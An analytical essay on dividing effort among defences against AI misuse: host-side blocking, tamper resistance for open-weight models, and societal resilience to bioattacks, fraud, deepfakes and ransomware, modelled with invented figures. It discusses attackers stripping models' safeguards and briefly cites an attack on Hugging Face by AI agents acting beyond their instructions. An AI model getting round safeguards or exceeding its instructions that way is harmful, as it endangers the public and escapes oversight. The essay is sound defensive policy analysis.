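If infections double every three days, finding an outbreak nine days sooner means finding it when it is one-eighth as large. But an early warning achieves little if officials dispute it for a week or hospitals have no spare beds.

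Respirators can protect people before anyone knows which disease is spreading. A well-fitted respirator traps small airborne particles whether they carry a familiar virus or one that a model helped to design. Better ventilation also reduces infection in shared rooms, whatever the virus. Neither is a complete defence, because some diseases spread through food, water or insects, and stockpiled respirators help only once people have them. But governments can buy and distribute this equipment before an attack.

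Stronger models will affect these defences differently. Screening that relies on recognising known sequences will become less effective unless researchers keep improving it, though AI can help them do this. Models may help inexperienced people find out why an experiment failed, which would make a lack of practical skill less of a barrier. Respirators will remain as effective as they are now. AI may speed up vaccine design, but people still have to test, manufacture and deliver vaccines, so an attacker could cause enormous harm before one arrives.

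### Fraud against individuals

A company can require two people to approve a large payment, but a pensioner who gets a panicked call from someone posing as their grandson usually decides alone. AI lets criminals write convincing messages to many such people at once and imitate familiar voices.

*Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* suggests spam filters and public awareness as defences against this kind of fraud. Both should help, but teaching people to spot fakes will become less effective over time. Looking for poor spelling is useless against a model that spells correctly, and listening for an unnatural voice will stop working as synthetic voices improve.

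Some precautions work no matter how good the fake is. The pensioner can hang up and call her grandson at the number she already has. Her bank can hold an unusually large transfer for a day and ask her about it. These measures rely on the criminal having to receive the money somewhere, much as a biological attacker has to obtain materials.

The essay also suggests insurance or compensation. British rules already require banks to refund many victims who were tricked into sending money, up to £85,000, with the sending and receiving banks sharing the cost. This gives both banks a reason to look for suspicious accounts, which customers can't do themselves. But refunds don't remove the cost of fraud or restore a victim's lost time or confidence, and they may make some customers less careful.

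As fraudsters and banks both get better models, people will probably find it harder to recognise fraudulent messages, while banks may get better at recognising fraudulent payments. Individuals will therefore depend more on companies to protect them. People who pay in cash or cryptocurrency, or whose banks don't have to give refunds, will benefit least from this protection.

### Sexual images that victims cannot prevent

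Fraud succeeds only if the victim does something, such as send money, but a sexual deepfake requires nothing from its target. A classmate can make one at home from an ordinary photograph on the target's social media page, and she may not learn about it until other pupils have seen it. Few people can live without any photographs of themselves online, and even if she removed her own, a friend may have posted one.

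This leaves almost no room for defence between the harmful use and the initial harm. Bernardi and colleagues list sexual deepfakes and AI-generated images of child abuse among the harms that open-weight models had already caused by 2024. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* gives the example of high-school pupils who use open-source systems to humiliate women and girls.

Governments can still discourage people from making the images. The threat of prosecution may deter a teenage student who is easy to identify, but it has less effect on an anonymous stranger in another country. Activity on the remaining deepfake websites did not fall after the US Take It Down Act passed the House.

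After an image appears, the main remedy is to remove it. The Take It Down Act requires websites to do so within 48 hours of a valid request. Websites can also keep a digital fingerprint of a known image and use it to block further copies. This can greatly reduce how many more people see the image, but some may already have seen it. A fingerprint also won't match a newly generated image of the same person, which someone can make in seconds.

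Better detection helps even less with fake sexual images than with fraud. A bank that recognises a fake invoice can stop the payment, but proving that a sexual image is fake doesn't end the victim's humiliation. Detection also misses images that pupils pass around on their own phones. Stronger models make the images more realistic and easier to make, while the victim gains little from having a stronger model herself, so protection probably shrinks as models improve. Filtering an image model's training data before release might prevent some of these images.

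### Countries that cannot adapt in time

Many of these defences rely on things that poorer countries lack. A country can't distribute vaccines quickly without clinics and reliable transport. A country with few electrical engineers may take far longer to restore power after an attack shuts down its grid. Officials in poorer countries may also have no contacts at the leading AI companies, so they may hear about a danger only when everyone else does. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that adaptation depends on institutions with enough money and technical ability, and that AI may create problems faster than those institutions can respond.

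One reply is that some defences spread easily. The PHP fix was free to everyone, and a large hosting company can install it for customers in many countries. A DNA seller in Germany that screens its orders and refuses a dangerous one also protects everyone the resulting disease might have reached, in any country.

Hospitals, sanitation and public trust don't spread this way. Poorer countries could buy some protection from foreign companies, but they would then depend on those companies' prices and on the decisions of the companies' home governments. Open-weight models are a partial alternative because local firms can run them to test their own country's systems. Trained people will still have to fix the flaws the models find.

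Keeping a model closed would not protect these countries for long either, because other developers may soon publish a similar one. These countries need help whether or not the model is released. But because they have fewer resources, a developer shouldn't judge a release only by how well its own country would cope. Published weights are available in every country on the same day, while some governments may need decades to prepare.

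### Attacks that may always favour the attacker

A more general objection is that defenders will never catch up with some attacks, however much they spend. An attacker needs only one way in, can choose when to attack, and may have to succeed only once.

It is hard to predict which attacks are like this. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* points out that researchers can't easily tell whether a model's skill at finding software flaws helps attackers or defenders more. The answer can also change over time. Car crashes became less deadly because engineers, lawmakers and drivers made many changes over decades, and early computer networks were much easier to attack than later ones.

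These examples don't fully answer the objection. Societies had time to learn from millions of small car accidents, but they might not recover from the first engineered pandemic. Bernardi and colleagues warn that some damage could become permanent if nobody stops it early. With sexual deepfakes, attackers already seem to have the advantage, because victims get no chance to defend themselves.

The best reply is that a defence can be valuable even if attackers keep the advantage. Respirators that halve infections save many lives even if the attack succeeds, and they slow the outbreak while doctors look for a treatment. Bernardi and colleagues also present adaptation as an addition to controls on AI, so their argument doesn't require it to work against every threat. If a type of attack permanently favours the attacker, the case for keeping that capability from spreading is stronger.

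### When resilience becomes an excuse

Kapoor and Narayanan see it as an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on AI companies. Critics object that a company could release a dangerous model, collect the benefits and leave hospitals, schools and volunteers to deal with the consequences.

The PHP case partly supports this complaint. Whittaker says that the people who maintain such software are badly underfunded and that the large technology companies that depend on it don't pay their share. AI has increased the number of reports maintainers receive, but the number of people who can handle them has stayed about the same. AI companies helped by scanning PHP and reporting flaws, though this also gave the maintainers more work.

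Under this framework, developers still need to release models carefully. Bernardi and colleagues recommend testing models before deployment, letting outsiders examine important decisions, and releasing models in stages so that society has longer to adapt. They also ask AI companies to share with governments what they learn about dangers.

Kapoor and Narayanan are more sceptical of restrictions. They argue that limits on AI companies burden people who have done nothing wrong, often before anyone has shown the feared harm will happen. To keep dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control open-weight models and access to capable closed ones, and it might keep asking for more power as models improved. If a cheaper way to train models defeated the restrictions, a society that had relied on them would be unprepared.

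They also explain why governments neglect resilience. Building it requires legislators, agencies, local authorities and companies to work together for years, whereas a president can restrict a few AI companies with one order. This is a good reason to improve government, but it also weakens their case. If governments are bad at building resilience, a developer can't justify releasing a model now by pointing to defences governments might build later.

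Self-interest might make governments act sooner. Jackson argues that AI accidents and misuse could become so common that countries would compete partly on how well they cope. A country that adopted AI later but lost less to such incidents might overtake one that adopted it first. He adds that companies, cities and individuals can contribute without waiting for a national plan.

Until then, a developer who cites resilience to justify a release should have to name the defence, say who is paying for it and show how many of the people at risk already have it. On 21 October, the developer of an open-weight model that could exploit the PHP flaws could have named the fix. But hardly anyone outside the large hosting companies had installed it, and perhaps half of the vulnerable systems will never get it.

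## Dividing effort between the layers

A government that learns how few websites have installed the PHP fix still has to decide how to spend its next million dollars. It could pay for faster updates, help hosting companies screen requests, or fund research on safeguards that are harder to remove. It needs a common unit to compare these options, and the number of successful attacks each would prevent is a convenient one.

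### A formula for harm

The harm from deliberate misuse is the number of attempts, multiplied by the share that gets past each layer and by the damage each success does:

$$H = N \times q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n \times D$$

$N$ is the number of attempts, $q_1$ is the share that gets past the first layer, and $D$ is the average damage per success. If better work on the first layer lowers $q_1$ by $\Delta q_1$, harm falls by:

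$$\Delta H = N \times \Delta q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_n \times D$$

The benefit of improving one layer therefore depends on how much the others let through. A company that blocks ten more attempts prevents ten attacks if nothing else would have stopped them, but only one if hospitals would have stopped the other nine anyway.

With open weights, many attempts never meet some of the layers, so the calculation has to treat hosted and stripped models separately:

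$$S = \left[N_h(1-b) + N_s(1-r)\right](1-d)$$

$S$ is the number of successful attacks. Attackers make $N_h$ attempts with hosted models, and the hosts block a share $b$ of them. Attackers make another $N_s$ attempts with models stripped of their safeguards, and tamper resistance, a shortage of chips or some other obstacle stops a share $r$ of these. Society's defences then stop a share $d$ of the remaining attempts.

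Suppose people make 100 attempts a year (all the numbers in this example are invented). Seventy use hosted models, and the hosts block 90% of those, so seven get through. The other 30 use stripped models, and no host blocks them. That means 37 attempts reach society's defences, which stop half, leaving 18.5 successes.

| Change | Successes | Prevented |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.5 | |
| Hosts block 95% instead of 90% | 16.75 | 1.75 |
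| Something stops 10% of attempts with stripped models | 17 | 1.5 |
| Society stops 60% instead of 50% | 14.8 | 3.7 |

Improving society's defences prevents the most successes because those defences apply to all 37 attempts, whichever kind of model the attacker used. Hosts can't achieve nearly as much, because even if they blocked everything, the 30 attempts with stripped models would still produce 15 successes. The gains overlap slightly, so all three changes together would prevent 6.3 successes, less than the 6.95 that the separate gains add up to.

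The formula leaves out harm that no user intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. It therefore makes research on honesty and on keeping agents within their instructions look worthless, so a funder has to judge that research separately.

### When blocked users switch to stripped models

The example assumes that attackers give up once a host blocks them. If half of the blocked attackers turn to stripped models instead, raising the hosts' blocking rate to 95% still blocks 3.5 more attempts, but 1.75 of those continue with a stripped model. Half of those succeed, so the gain falls from 1.75 successful attempts prevented to 0.875.

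Switching makes the other two changes more valuable. Of the 63 attempts that hosts were already blocking, 31.5 move to stripped models, so 68.5 attempts reach society's defences instead of 37. Stopping 10% of the attempts with stripped models now prevents about 3.1 successes, and raising society's share to 60% prevents 6.85. The unknown rate of switching therefore affects the whole comparison, including the case for measures that don't involve hosts.

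### How long each gain lasts

A measure that works well this year may do little the year after. If it prevents $g$ successes a year at first, and its effect halves every $T$ years, the total it ever prevents is:

$$G = \int_0^\infty g \, 2^{-t/T} \, dt = \frac{gT}{\ln 2} \approx 1.44\,gT$$

A gain that halves every six months has a total effect equal to about 0.72 years at its starting level, compared with 7.2 years for one that halves every five years. Suppose a tamper-resistant safeguard stops 10% of the attempts with stripped models at first, and its effect halves every six months. It would prevent about 1.1 successful attempts in total. The improvement in society's defences would prevent 26.7 if its effect halved every five years.

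These half-lives are invented too, though the direction of the difference between them is plausible. Tests overturned much of the early confidence in TAR within about two years, while offline backups keep working as long as staff maintain them. Maintaining backups and retraining a host's classifiers both cost money, so a fair comparison has to include the cost of keeping each measure effective.

Durability matters less to someone who cares mainly about the next few years. Over two years, the longer-lasting gain is worth only about 2.6 times as much as the short-lived one. Lasting defences may also take a long time to build. If the improvement in society's defences took nearly 21 months to arrive, it would prevent no more attacks in those two years than the tamper-resistant safeguard, which would work from the first day.

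### What improvement costs and where money goes now

A funder needs to know the gain per dollar. In the original example, ignoring durability, improving society's defences gains more per dollar than improving the hosts' controls if it costs less than 2.1 times as much. If half of the blocked attackers switch to stripped models, that threshold rises to 7.8 times.

Very little is known about these costs. Researchers sometimes know what a measure costs but not how many attacks it prevents. For example, the filter in *Deep Ignorance* took less than 1% as much computing as training the model, but nobody knows how many attackers it would stop. The next improvement may also cost much more than the last, because people usually fix the easy problems first.

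Public spending figures group money by funder or subject, so they don't show how much goes to each layer. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, reports that the foundation Coefficient Giving committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025. The *AI safety funder bulletin* puts the foundation's total giving that year at around $1 billion, so AI safety may have received about a third. The $351 million could include work on every layer, as well as research unrelated to misuse.

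The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which supports work against global catastrophes, gave 86% of its 2025 funding to AI and 7% to biological risks, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The analysis sorted 89 organisations by briefly examining their websites. Some of the biological work would count as societal resilience, and some of the AI work might too.

Companies have started to pay for resilience as well. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a package of AI tools, training and technical help for organisations that run essential services, initially in the United States. Because the package includes OpenAI's own products, it may cost the company well under $1 billion.

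The company's non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, has given away much less. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026) reports grants of about $41 million in 2025, or 0.025% of the value of those holdings. The foundation names AI resilience as one of its three initial priority programmes, but the $41 million covers all its grants.

*A genealogy of AI safety*, a history of the field's research directions, classifies about 60% of the events it recorded from 2024 to 2026 as technical safety. Work on foundations and strategy fell from 67% of events in 2005–2013 to 6% in 2024–2026. A single event could be cheap or very expensive, so these shares are a poor guide to budgets.

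*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) calls resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. This may be true of funding labelled as AI safety. But hospitals already buy backups to protect against fires and ordinary criminals, and surveys of AI safety funding don't count those purchases. Neglect is a reason to spend more only if it has left cheap improvements undone, as it probably has in small hospitals that still run unsupported software.

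### Layers that fail together

Multiplying the shares gives the right answer only if an attacker who gets past one layer is no more likely than anyone else to get past the next. Dung and Mai (2025) work out the two extremes in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. If ten safeguards each fail one time in ten, independently, they all fail together one time in 10 billion. If whatever defeats one defeats them all, they fail together one time in ten, and nine of them add no protection.

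Real layers fall between these extremes, partly because attackers differ in skill. Suppose 100 attackers each make one attempt. Twenty are experts, who get past each of two layers 80% of the time, and the other 80 are amateurs, who get past each layer 5% of the time. On average, each layer stops 80% of attempts, so multiplying the averages gives four attempts that get past both. The actual number is about 13, and experts make almost all of them, so stopping every amateur would barely reduce the total.

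The same can happen within one layer, as with OpenAI's two checks for hacking, which miss many of the same cases.

One event can also weaken several layers. A more capable open-weight model lets attackers avoid hosts and helps them find flaws in hospital software. And if a host's monitoring, a bank's fraud checks and a hospital's security tools rely on the same AI model, a trick that fools it could defeat all three.

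Dung and Mai conclude that researchers should often prefer a safeguard that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable. They compared seven techniques for aligning AI models against seven conditions that might defeat them. Three techniques that are easy to adopt shared almost all their weaknesses because they depend on the same training process. The two techniques with the fewest weaknesses were expensive or would produce less capable models. The comparison is exploratory and does not cover hosts or hospitals.

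The same reasoning makes DNA screening a good complement to an AI company's classifiers, because removing a model's safeguards does not make a DNA seller more likely to fill an order.

### What the proposed splits depend on

People who put resilience first must believe that many attempts at misuse will reach society's defences whatever developers do, and that money can improve those defences in time. Kapoor and colleagues expect highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad mix of defences centred on resilience, with alignment as one part.

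Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI transforms society. This creates a problem for their proposal, because hospitals and government agencies have to go through that slow process to protect themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute that attackers don't face the same delay. Their proposal therefore works best where a few organisations can protect many others, as when a hosting company updates thousands of websites.

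Toner also puts resilience first, but wants limited delay to support it. She confines her argument to misuse, because people have long experience adapting to dangerous tools but none living with machines more capable than themselves. Kapoor and Narayanan accept some delay too, and think testing models before release could help if it gave defenders more time.

Spending heavily on safeguards for open-weight models makes sense only if stripped models account for many of the attempts and the safeguards stop a useful share of those attempts for long enough to matter. If 70 of the 100 attempts used stripped models, stopping 10% of those would prevent 3.5 successes instead of 1.5. Data filtering could do more than the example suggests if hosts ran the same filtered model, because it would then also hinder attackers who got past the hosts' controls.

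Casper and colleagues set out 16 open technical problems in this area. They don't argue for a particular split of effort, and they say other strategies may be crucial too. Some of their proposed research would track how open models spread and how people modify and use them. It could replace some of the guesses in a calculation like this one with measurements, though it would not directly stop an attack.

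Özcan and colleagues want to combine tiered release with preparation for the misuse that happens anyway. They insist that preparation must reinforce control over releases, not replace it, and that a developer should not release a model at all if it can't do so safely. For models between full release and no release, they suggest letting approved researchers download the weights, as some medical databases do with sensitive records, or letting researchers work with a model without holding its weights.

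Supporters of this approach must believe that tests can identify a dangerous model before release, and that withholding it will reduce the number of attacks. Withholding a model achieves little if another company publishes a similar one. Özcan and colleagues want safety institutes in different countries to develop common standards, because one developer can freely publish what another considers too dangerous. Approved downloads are also risky, because a single leaked copy could make the weights public permanently.

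Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang make the most restrictive proposal Toner discusses, which is to keep dangerous AI away from malicious actors indefinitely. They would track advanced chips, protect model weights from theft and build in technical safeguards. Anyone who prefers this approach must believe that the limits can last, that attackers will not find substitutes, and that society could not cope with the attacks that would otherwise occur.

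Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation really want a delay of a year or two. They expect very rapid progress and worry at least as much about AI taking control as about misuse. Their position is easier to defend than an indefinite ban, because a restriction doesn't need to last long if the critical period is short.

Limits on release can also weaken society's defences by taking open models away from people who use them for security work. In the original example, a limit that stopped 10% of the attempts with stripped models would prevent 1.5 successful attacks. But if it also lowered the share of attempts that society stops from 50% to less than about 45.6%, it would cause more successful attacks than it prevented. Honest users would also lose the other benefits of open weights, which the formula does not count.

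### How the answer changes with the type of harm

The table applies the formula to 100 attempts at each of three harms. The numbers are again invented but roughly reflect how the harms differ. Hosts block 90% of the attempts they encounter, and nothing blocks attempts that use stripped models or image models that never had safeguards. The last three rows show how many successes one more percentage point would prevent.

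| | Hospital ransomware | Sexual deepfakes | Biological attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts through hosts | 70 | 10 | 70 |
| Share society stops | 50% | 5% | 95% |
| Successes | 18.5 | 86.5 | 1.85 |
| One more point of blocking by hosts | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| One more point against privately run models | 0.15 | 0.86 | 0.015 |
| One more point stopped by society | 0.37 | 0.91 | 0.37 |

For ransomware, a point of protection from hosts is worth almost as much as a point from society, so the choice depends mainly on what each costs and how long it lasts. For deepfakes, hosts make little difference because most people in the example run the image model themselves. Another point of protection from society would be valuable, but there is hardly any way to get it because the victim can't intervene before the harm occurs. Filtering an image model's training data before release and removing images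 quickly to limit the damage are therefore more promising.

In the biological example, an extra percentage point from society is worth more than ten times as much as one from hosts. Society already stops 95% of the attempts, so stopping 96% would prevent a fifth of the remaining successes. But the last few points are often the hardest to gain, so a cheap improvement that hosts can make immediately could still be a better use of money than an expensive one in DNA screening.

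### When one success would be catastrophic

Adding up successes makes sense when each does limited damage. With an engineered pandemic, the chance of even one success matters more. If attacks succeed independently of one another and the expected number of successes is $\lambda$, that chance is:

$$P = 1 - e^{-\lambda}$$

In the original example, 18.5 successes are expected a year, so at least one is practically certain. Improving society's defences lowers the expected number to 14.8, which hardly changes this. If attempts were 100 times rarer, the expected number of successes would be 0.185 a year. The chance of a catastrophe in the first year would then be about 17%, and the same improvement would lower it to 14%. Over ten years, it would lower the chance from 84% to 77%.

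To keep the ten-year chance below 1%, defenders would have to cut the expected number of successes to about 0.001 a year, roughly 1/184 of its starting value. Three layers could do this if they failed independently and each let through a sixth of what it does now. Putting nearly all the money into one layer, even the one with the highest gain per dollar, is therefore risky when a single success would be catastrophic. Measures that reduce the damage of a successful attack, such as respirators, are also worth more in that case because they can help after every other layer has failed.

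This also strengthens the case for limits on release, because a government may not get a second chance to impose them.

The comparison can depend mainly on the size of the possible damage. If one biological attack did as much harm as 10,000 ransomware attacks, an expected 0.00185 biological successes would be as bad as the 18.5 ransomware successes. A small disagreement about the tiny probability of a biological success could then reverse the choice between the two, and the evidence on uplift is too weak to settle such a disagreement.

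### What each actor can change

No company or government controls the whole budget. Each can change only some of the numbers in the formula, so the best use of its money may differ from the best split for society.

If one company hosts 20 of the 70 attempts on hosted models, raising its blocking rate from 90% to 95% prevents only 0.5 successes, and fewer if the people it blocks go to a competitor with weaker controls. But the company can also help defenders outside its service. OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* describes a programme that gives vetted developers and US government partners access to a specialised biology model for pandemic preparedness. If this improves disease detection, it will help against attackers even if they use another company's model or no model at all.

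A company that publishes a model's weights has to do most of its safety work before release, by filtering the training data, testing a version with the safeguards removed, and hosting the model for a while.

Governments can require every host or DNA seller in their territory to meet the same standard, so fewer attackers move to a careless competitor. They can also pay for protection that a small hospital can't afford. Özcan and colleagues want national agencies to collect reports of AI incidents systematically, so that officials notice new kinds of misuse early. They also recommend exercises that combine several kinds of attack, since a real crisis might involve a disease outbreak and a cyberattack at the same time.

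A charitable funder should consider who would pay without its help. AI companies have commercial and legal reasons to improve their own classifiers, but the companies that depend on PHP have left its maintainers short of money for years. Even if a dollar spent on either prevented the same number of attacks, the funder would probably achieve more by giving to the maintainers, because an AI company might have paid for the classifier anyway.

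For a researcher, skills matter as much as money. An expert in training language models can't easily repair a hospital's network, but she may be able to improve data filtering or test how long a tamper-resistant model withstands hobbyists' attempts to remove its safeguards. She could also work with hosts to study what blocked users do next. In the original example, better blocking would prevent 1.75 attacks a year if no blocked users switched to stripped models, but it would prevent no attacks if they all did.
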